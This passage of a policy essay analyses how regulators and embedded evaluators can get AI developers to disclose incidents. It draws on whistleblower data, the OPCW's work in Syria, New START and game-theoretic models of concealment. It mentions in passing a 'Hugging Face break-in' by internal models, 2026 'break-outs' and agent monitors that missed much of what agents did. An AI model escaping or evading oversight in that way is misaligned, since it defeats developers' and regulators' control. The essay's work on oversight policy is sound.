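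OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment covers less than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four groups well chosen but points out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. A group with that task would be more likely to find out that a team had loosened a filter to save time.

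OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, defended the program as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use." OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a broader follow-up in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

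The restriction on internal-only models greatly limits what the public can learn. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but could not publish the result.

Another of Transluce's terms is more favorable to disclosure. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. In Dye's model, silent sellers are protected because buyers can't tell whether they have information to disclose. OpenAI won't have that protection when it refuses a request, because readers will know it withheld something. It could still have good reasons for refusing, and readers would have to judge them without seeing the material.

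A developer may also want to control publication because it could reasonably expect its opponents in a lawsuit to quote anything an assessor publishes. In November, for example, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Who pays, and what else evaluators depend on

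Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the work was too urgent to wait for a better funding system. In the long run, Anthropic wants the money to come from pooled or government sources, which would resemble Gujarat's central fund. AI developers would probably still choose their own evaluators unless the fund also assigned them.

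On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that they wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with frontier developers and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. If that work counts as significant business, the arrangement fails the first condition even if Accenture's evaluators are scrupulous.

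METR avoids this problem by refusing payment from AI companies. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, which mostly frees it from needing clients. But it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial." It also shares a research center with some developers' staff, and some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

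An evaluator can therefore depend on access as it would on a fee, because one that specializes in unreleased models has no work if developers stop giving it access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such a law would not protect an evaluator that publishes bad news if the developer could replace it with another.

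### Rivals, institutions and private groups as inspectors

In arms control, the inspected country seldom pays the inspectors or chooses them freely. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla et al., 2026) classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements by who carries them out. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspected them in 26%, and an outside body did in 21%.

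Institutions have a much larger role when one country accuses another of cheating. They carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data but run only 21% of all mechanisms. They also tend to have access to wider areas, whereas countries that inspect each other focus on individual items.

A rival probably has the strongest motive to look for a violation, but it also gains the most from any secrets it sees. Other countries are also less likely to believe its accusations than those of an international institution. An institution has less use for the secrets, but its members may be reluctant to provoke a crisis, as IAEA members have been with special inspections.

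Private groups have inspected less often, and none of the categories above covers a firm that the inspected party hires. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. The group's scientists worked where the US government had no inspectors, and they didn't depend on Soviet money. But much like an embedded evaluator, they had no legal right to be there and could stay only as long as the Soviet authorities allowed.

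Chennery and colleagues recommend that individual governments inspect AI laboratories first, while countries prepare an international body. Their evidence for this is weak. It comes from a short research sprint in April 2026 that counted treaty provisions, including some that no country has ever used, and didn't measure how well they worked. Two countries also have little reason to create an institution just for themselves, so comparing bilateral and multilateral agreements doesn't show much about whether national or international inspectors are better. And when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles, each could retaliate in kind, which a laboratory can't do to its government.

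### How employees raise the chance of discovery

Employees already know things that an inspector would have to search for. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors find a concealed incident, *k* the number of employees who know about it, and *w* the chance that any one of them reports it. If they decide independently, the overall chance of discovery is

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*) × (1 − *w*)ᵏ

The table assumes a 20% chance that inspectors find the incident and a cost of $40 million to disclose it.

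| Employees who know | Chance that each one reports | Overall chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 20% | $160 million |
| 3 | 2% | 25% | $122 million |
| 10 | 2% | 35% | $75 million |
| 50 | 2% | 71% | $16 million |
| 10 | 0.5% | 24% | $127 million |

The last row shows how much a company could gain by frightening its staff. In practice, employees don't decide independently, because colleagues talk to each other and a single dismissal can make all of them more cautious. Managers who keep *k* small also have fewer engineers to help repair the fault.

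Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and collected 58 pieces of information about each. The cases span 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported, and about four-fifths of these were mid-level employees or executives.

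Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organization, but more than 80% eventually went to someone outside it. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, and reporting harmed the whistleblower's career in 43% to 57%. Four of the 30 received death threats. (The ranges reflect missing information.)

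At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and money played a part for 27%, although rewards were rarely available. Beri and Baker tried to allow for people's tendency to give flattering accounts of their motives. They recommend paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do. Under California's SB 53, where the maximum fine is $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000 per violation, which may not compensate a well-paid researcher for a lost career. Under the EU's rules, the same share could reach €90 million for reporting a company with €10 billion in turnover.

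The study can't show how likely an employee is to report, because it includes only people who did so successfully. The lists also overrepresent famous cases, which probably explains why just 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. Beri and Baker acknowledge both problems but still recommend anonymous channels, because fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40% of their sample. Those people all reported anyway, and the data don't include employees whom fear kept silent.

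### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces an October 9 statement in which OpenAI's research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published." The leaders denied that the researchers' safety concerns had played any part in the firings and said the company doesn't dismiss employees for raising concerns.

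The researchers dispute this. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes he was actually fired for warning that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He considers the official reason a pretext.

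Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation and the researchers say they haven't seen specific accusations. OpenAI may be right that the researchers broke a rule, and a company that gives evaluators access to its secrets needs rules on how staff share them. But employees who don't know where the limit is are likely to share less than the rules allow. In a post that CNBC quoted, Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak" and worry about searches of their personal phones.

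The law gives employees in this position limited protection. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible people within the company. It does not list private evaluators, so an engineer who tells METR about a loosened filter may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

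OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, agreed the following month, restrict such conversations further. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that outsiders find out what they have missed through interviews, and that none of the four groups can read the company's internal messages.

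Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and honest mistakes of memory. In the running example, however, one colleague's recollection might be the only evidence that the filter was loosened. If that colleague were on the approved list and told Apollo, the developer could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't report the loosened filter unless it found a record of the change.

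## Keeping disclosure going over many years

Transluce's first assignment at OpenAI lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months. A developer that never expects to see its evaluators again risks only fines, lawsuits and bad publicity if they catch it hiding something. If it expects to deal with the same inspector for ten years, it also risks losing the benefits that her trust brings each year, such as faster approvals or access to government customers.

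### What future dealings are worth

Let *g* be what the developer gains by hiding an incident this year, and *b* the yearly benefit of the inspector's trust. The chance of discovery is *p*, as before. The weight that the developer puts on next year is δ, so at δ = 0.95 a dollar next year counts for 95 cents today. If the inspector discovers the concealment, she withdraws the benefit for good, starting next year. The developer then loses *b*δ next year, *b*δ² the year after and so on, which adds up to *b*δ ÷ (1 − δ). Honesty pays when

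*g* ≤ *p*δ*b* ÷ (1 − δ)

Suppose hiding the incident is worth as much as three years of trust (*g* = 3 and *b* = 1), and the chance of discovery is 50%. The developer then does better by being honest if δ is at least 0.86. At δ = 0.95 the right-hand side is 9.5, so the developer would stay honest even without a fine.

The weight on next year, δ, also depends on whether the inspector's trust will still be useful to the developer. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that one developer wins a decisive lead. The winner then no longer needs that trust, and the others have lost the market in which it was useful. This risk lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. The right-hand side falls to about 1.6, and the developer does better by hiding the incident.

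| Yearly chance of a decisive lead | δ | Largest gain that honesty survives, 50% chance of discovery | Largest gain that honesty survives, 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 4.6 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

An agreement to slow AI development could help sustain disclosure, because it would make a sudden decisive lead less likely. Amodo, which builds tools for pacing automated AI development, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such tools. But a slowdown would hold only if developers declared their work honestly, so the slowdown and disclosure partly depend on each other.

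The calculation also assumes that the inspector never forgives, which may be hard for a government that relies on the developer's models. With δ = 0.95 and a 50% chance of discovery, she would have to withhold the benefit for eight years to outweigh a gain of 3. A permanent break also hurts honest developers that she wrongly accuses. If she has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest developer each year, the largest gain that the threat of a permanent break can outweigh falls from 9.5 to 4.4.

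By the same arithmetic, if an agreement has an expiry date, the developer gains more by hiding than by disclosing once fewer than eight years remain. An inspector who foresees this may stop offering benefits for those last years. But then the developer has no later benefits to lose in the years just before them, so it has reason to hide then too, and cooperation can fail from the start. Cooperation can survive if both sides think the agreement is likely to be renewed.

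### When candor brings stricter rules

Soviet planners often based a factory's next target on its latest output, so a manager who revealed the factory's full capacity got a harder target the following year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An AI developer faces it when a regulator uses an honest report as a reason to tighten the rules.

Suppose the developer in the running example reports the loosened filter, and the regulator responds by requiring constant monitoring that costs $5 million a year. At δ = 0.95, those payments are worth $95 million today, more than twice the $40 million that disclosure would otherwise cost. Even if the requirement is sensible and not meant as punishment, the developer will count it as a cost of disclosing.

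Developers have some reason to expect that disclosing incidents will lead to wider reporting requirements. After the break-outs of 2026 became public, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act reportedly widened incident reporting. This doesn't prove that the disclosures caused the change, but lawmakers would be foolish to ignore what they had learned.

One remedy is to fix the rules for a set period. British regulators of energy and telephone companies have set price caps that last several years, and a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next review. A regulator could similarly promise that nothing a developer reports will lead to stricter standards for three years. If the eventual rule is permanent, the promise reduces the developer's cost only from $95 million to $81 million. But a rule about one generation of models may be obsolete after three years, in which case the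 promise would save the developer the rule's entire cost of about $14 million.

The regulator would still need to order the developer to fix the fault it reported, and to act at once against a serious danger. Developers may also time their reports to their advantage. A utility that expects a review next year has a reason to postpone savings until afterwards, and a developer could likewise hold back an incident until new rules are final. Short reporting deadlines limit this, as long as the developer can't also postpone reading its logs.

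### Lighter inspection for a good record

In the 1980s American environmental regulators seldom pursued the violations they found, and the expected fines were small compared with the cost of compliance. Yet firms complied much of the time. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator inspects one group of companies rarely and another often, with heavier penalties for the second group. A company caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second and has to pass inspections to get back. The prospect of moving between groups can make companies comply more often than the fines alone would.

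Suppose answering inspectors costs an AI developer $1 million a year in the lightly inspected group and $11 million in the heavily inspected group. If the regulator catches a developer concealing an incident and moves it to the heavily inspected group for three years, the extra cost has a present value of about $27 million. With a 20% chance of discovery and only California's maximum fine of $1 million, disclosing is cheaper than concealing if disclosure costs the developer less than $250,000. Adding the three years of heavy inspection raises that limit to about $7 million, still far below the $40 million in the running example.

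The result depends on what counts as a good record. If the regulator moved every developer that reported an incident to the second group, honest reporting would cost $27 million too. A clean record can also be weak evidence of compliance. Heyes (1998), reviewing the economics of enforcement, points out that an official compliance rate of 70% means only that inspectors have not established a violation at 70% of firms. A developer that rarely reads its logs could have a spotless record, so the regulator should reward declarations that inspectors have confirmed rather than an absence of reported incidents.

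*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposes a cheaper variant in which the regulator moves firms into the heavily inspected group at random and lets them out only after an inspection finds them in compliance. Random entry would have a further advantage in the case of AI developers, because reporting an incident would not affect a developer's chance of entering that group.

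The evidence for Harrington's explanation is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had volunteers move between two such groups in a laboratory. The volunteers' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which the researchers attribute to people's limited ability to calculate the best strategy. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the original puzzle, that the agency tolerates violations in some areas in exchange for better compliance in others. An AI regulator might do this by overlooking late paperwork from a developer that reports incidents quickly.

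The IAEA rewards openness in a similar way. A country can accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to places beyond its declared nuclear sites. If the agency finds no sign that declared material has gone missing or that the country has undeclared material or activities, it draws its "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It did so for South Africa in 2010. The agency can then cut routine inspections at declared sites. For spent fuel at ordinary power reactors, for example, it can aim to detect a diversion within a year instead of three months. The agency reviews the conclusion every year, so a country can lose it.

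The country has to open more places to inspectors before it gets fewer visits. A developer could make the same exchange by giving an inspector complete network records and free access to staff in return for fewer scheduled inspections. But lighter inspection lowers the chance of discovery. At δ = 0.95, the regulator in the first example could let that chance fall from 50% to 16% before a developer would gain by hiding an incident. If there were also a 10% chance each year of a decisive lead, even a 50% chance of discovery would be slightly too low, so the regulator could not relax inspections at all.

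### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people at Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. By July 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had verified the destruction of all these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities, but this did not establish that Syria had declared everything.

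A special OPCW team began investigating that question in April 2014. According to the OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria often said that it could not obtain the original paperwork or that none existed. The team relied on samples, site visits and interviews instead. Over 24 rounds of talks, Syria amended its declaration 17 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities, work on five more chemical agents and several thousand munitions.

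Like Iraq in the 1990s, Syria seems to have admitted mainly what inspectors had already worked out, so these corrections did not show that it had become candid. In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Following Discussions Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2021), the organization's head said that the corrections were "always in line with" his team's findings. At one production site, samples taken over seven years consistently showed traces of nerve agents that Syrian experts could not explain.

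The government also had an unusually strong reason to hide weapons. Investigators confirmed 20 uses of chemical weapons in Syria after it joined the convention, and attributed several to government forces and others to the Islamic State. A complete declaration would have exposed weapons that the government was still using, so it gained far more from hiding them than from any benefit the OPCW could offer.

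In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind three attacks and settle all open questions. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member countries suspended its voting rights, a punishment that Newsday notes no member had received before. Syria then refused a visa to the OPCW team's lead technical expert and made financial and other demands, and by September 2023 the OPCW had still not held the 25th round of talks. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) argues that the suspension had the opposite of its intended effect.

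The timing supports this view, although Syria had already ignored the 90-day deadline. Voting rights in the OPCW were probably worth little to a government fighting a civil war. Once the organization had withdrawn them, it also had one less benefit it could threaten to take away, which is a weakness of any punishment that withdraws everything at once.

### A new government reopens the file

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited inspectors to look again. In May 2026, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Inspectors had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they had not found these weapons in more than a decade of checking. Additional years of inspection add little to the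 chance of discovery if the inspected government controls where inspectors can go.

On June 15 Syria amended its declaration again. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* lists the additions as a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency, adds that inspectors identified more suspicious equipment in early November.

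Syria's new government has much less to lose by disclosing than Assad did. It can blame the hidden weapons on its predecessor, it is prosecuting suspects from the old regime, and it wants better relations with Western countries. The EPA applies the same reasoning when it offers special terms to new owners of a facility. A new owner or chief executive of an AI developer would also have less to be ashamed of, so a regulator could ask for a new declaration when one takes over and offer similar terms.

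However, a willing government can't always correct an old omission. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) recorded in May that Syria had resolved only 7 of 26 issues. More than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the program, and 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Assad's officials hid or destroyed records, land mines block some sites, and Israel bombed others. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW said in an interview that he didn't expect the declaration ever to be 100% accurate.

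The OPCW nevertheless restored Syria's voting rights on July 9. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, writes that the council acted by consensus and cited the new government's cooperation. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures first, and SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, notes that Syria had not fully done so. But in November 2025 the members had changed the procedure so that the council could take progress into account. The OPCW therefore rewarded Syria for partial compliance, whereas Iraq got no relief until everything was settled. The drawback is that the next country to lose its voting rights may expect the OPCW to relax its conditions too.

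The weapons found in May show that the inspectors had good reason to keep asking questions. Russia, a longtime ally of Assad, objects that the OPCW dragged out the process for more than a decade for political reasons, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The number of issues did grow from 24 in 2023 to 26 in 2026, even as Syria amended its declaration, so a government could reasonably wonder whether the questions would ever end.

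### New START

Syria made its declarations to an organization in return for its trust, whereas the United States and Russia exchanged theirs with each other under the New START treaty. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed in total and at each missile and submarine base. Each also notified the other when missiles moved. For example, the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its Votkinsk factory, which helped American satellites track the missile.

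Under New START, each country could conduct 18 short-notice inspections a year. In up to ten of these, the host declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile at a base, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one missile in ten carried more than its host declared, inspectors choosing ten at random would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. In 2011 both countries used all 18 inspections, and by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

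The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 (U.S. State Department, 2023). In February 2023 it suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, though it promised to stay within its limits. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would resume participation only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and arms control talks included Britain and France, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

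The United States responded by withholding its own data from March 2023 and its notifications from June. In the repeated-dealings formula, this withdraws *b*, which should make the other side reconsider. It didn't bring Russia back, probably because Russia valued the American data less than the leverage it hoped to gain over Ukraine. The exchange ended over a separate dispute, not because anyone had caught Russia with thousands of hidden warheads. Similarly, South Africa had seen little point in nuclear concessions while sanctions over apartheid continued.

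The loss of information weakened verification gradually. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number. Satellites could still rule out a large violation 22 months after the data stopped, but they could not rule out a small one.

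In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's limits for one more year without verification. President Trump told a reporter it sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not formally respond before the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*, 2026). That day, Trump called instead for a new, modernized treaty (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). The two countries still carry out some older measures to reduce nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

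The simple model predicts that parties will cheat as an agreement nears its end. No large violation came to light in New START's last years, perhaps because a few extra warheads were worth little to either country, or because both still hoped for a successor treaty. But there were no inspections after 2020, so it is hard to be sure that no large violation occurred.

### Help or punishment

Specialists in international law disagree about what a regime should do when a party does not comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments usually intend to keep their treaties, and that violations mostly come from ambiguous wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time a government needs to adapt. They recommended clearer rules, technical help and continuing discussion over sanctions, which they considered expensive and seldom effective.

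George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that many treaties have high compliance because they require little. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. In the formula, a shallow agreement has a small *g*. Even with δ at 0.76, a developer still has reason to be honest if hiding is worth no more than one year of trust, but not if it is worth three.

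A recent nuclear proposal is an example of what they meant by a shallow agreement. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, and Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggested that each country pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. All three are already below that number, and satellites can count the launchers without inspections. The countries would probably comply, but that would be weak evidence of whether they could keep a promise that required them to give something up. Lewis presents the pledge as a way to gain time for talks.

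Syria provides evidence for both sides. Its new government lacks protective equipment and trained staff, and the OPCW has drawn up a list of what it needs, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. Assad's government also received help with its first declaration, but lack of capacity can't explain why it denied a visa to the leading expert. Sanctions didn't make his government honest either, although suspending its vote was much weaker than the enforcement Downs and his colleagues had in mind.

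The evidence that punishment works is better for companies. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American factories and found that a fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant, because the fine changed their operators' view of how strict the regulator was. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. However, regulators could measure these violations at a pipe, and a company that hides an AI incident is harder to catch.

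### Rules and models that change within months

AI law has many of the problems that Chayes and Chayes described. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control," and developers discovered in 2026 that their monitors missed much of what their agents did. Companies may need months to build the logging they need to comply with a new rule. If regulators impose fines during that time, they punish companies that are still learning along with those that are concealing information.

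New START had a commission to resolve disputes about its rules. The commission had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. AI developers can release several models between meetings that far apart, so an AI commission would have to meet more often and answer urgent questions within days. It would also need a fallback in case a party stops attending, since discussion could not resolve Russia's refusal to hold any meetings in 2023 and 2024.

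The argument by Downs and his colleagues is a reason for caution about early success. If all six signatories of the White House accord hire an auditor by the deadline, this will mainly show that hiring one was easy. A better test is whether a rule leads a developer to report something it would otherwise have kept to itself. When lawmakers extend reporting to more embarrassing incidents, they also have to raise the chance of discovery or the loss from being caught. If a new duty triples the gain from hiding an incident, the expected loss from hiding it must also triple.

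A regulator can use a developer's corrections to judge whether it is struggling to report accurately or concealing something. A developer that is merely struggling will sometimes report too much as well as too little, and will correct some mistakes before anyone asks. If its corrections always match what inspectors have just found, as Syria's did, it probably needs enforcement more than help. The regulator could therefore begin with assistance and become stricter if the corrections suggest concealment.

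Declarations also lose their value faster in AI than in nuclear arms control. The United States could still draw useful conclusions about Russian missiles almost two years after it last received data, but a developer's account of its most capable model may be out of date after the next training run. A developer that stopped reporting because of an unrelated dispute would leave the regulator without current information within months. The law could require an automatic inspection after a missed report, and require developers to keep reporting during disputes over copyright or exports.

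A law could fix the consequences of disclosure for several years, including who sees a report and which penalties it can lead to, while letting technical standards change every few months. This could reconcile frequent change with the promise of stable rules needed to counter the ratchet effect. The developer would know what happens if it reports a failure, even without knowing exactly what it will have to test next year.

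The equipment for checking should last longer than the rules too. Amodo notes that some verification tools can support several rules, while others work for only one. A device that records traffic on a data center's network would remain useful if the rules stopped limiting the size of training runs and instead limited the use of AI in research. Amodo is testing such devices on a rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack Lucid's equipment and publish the failures.
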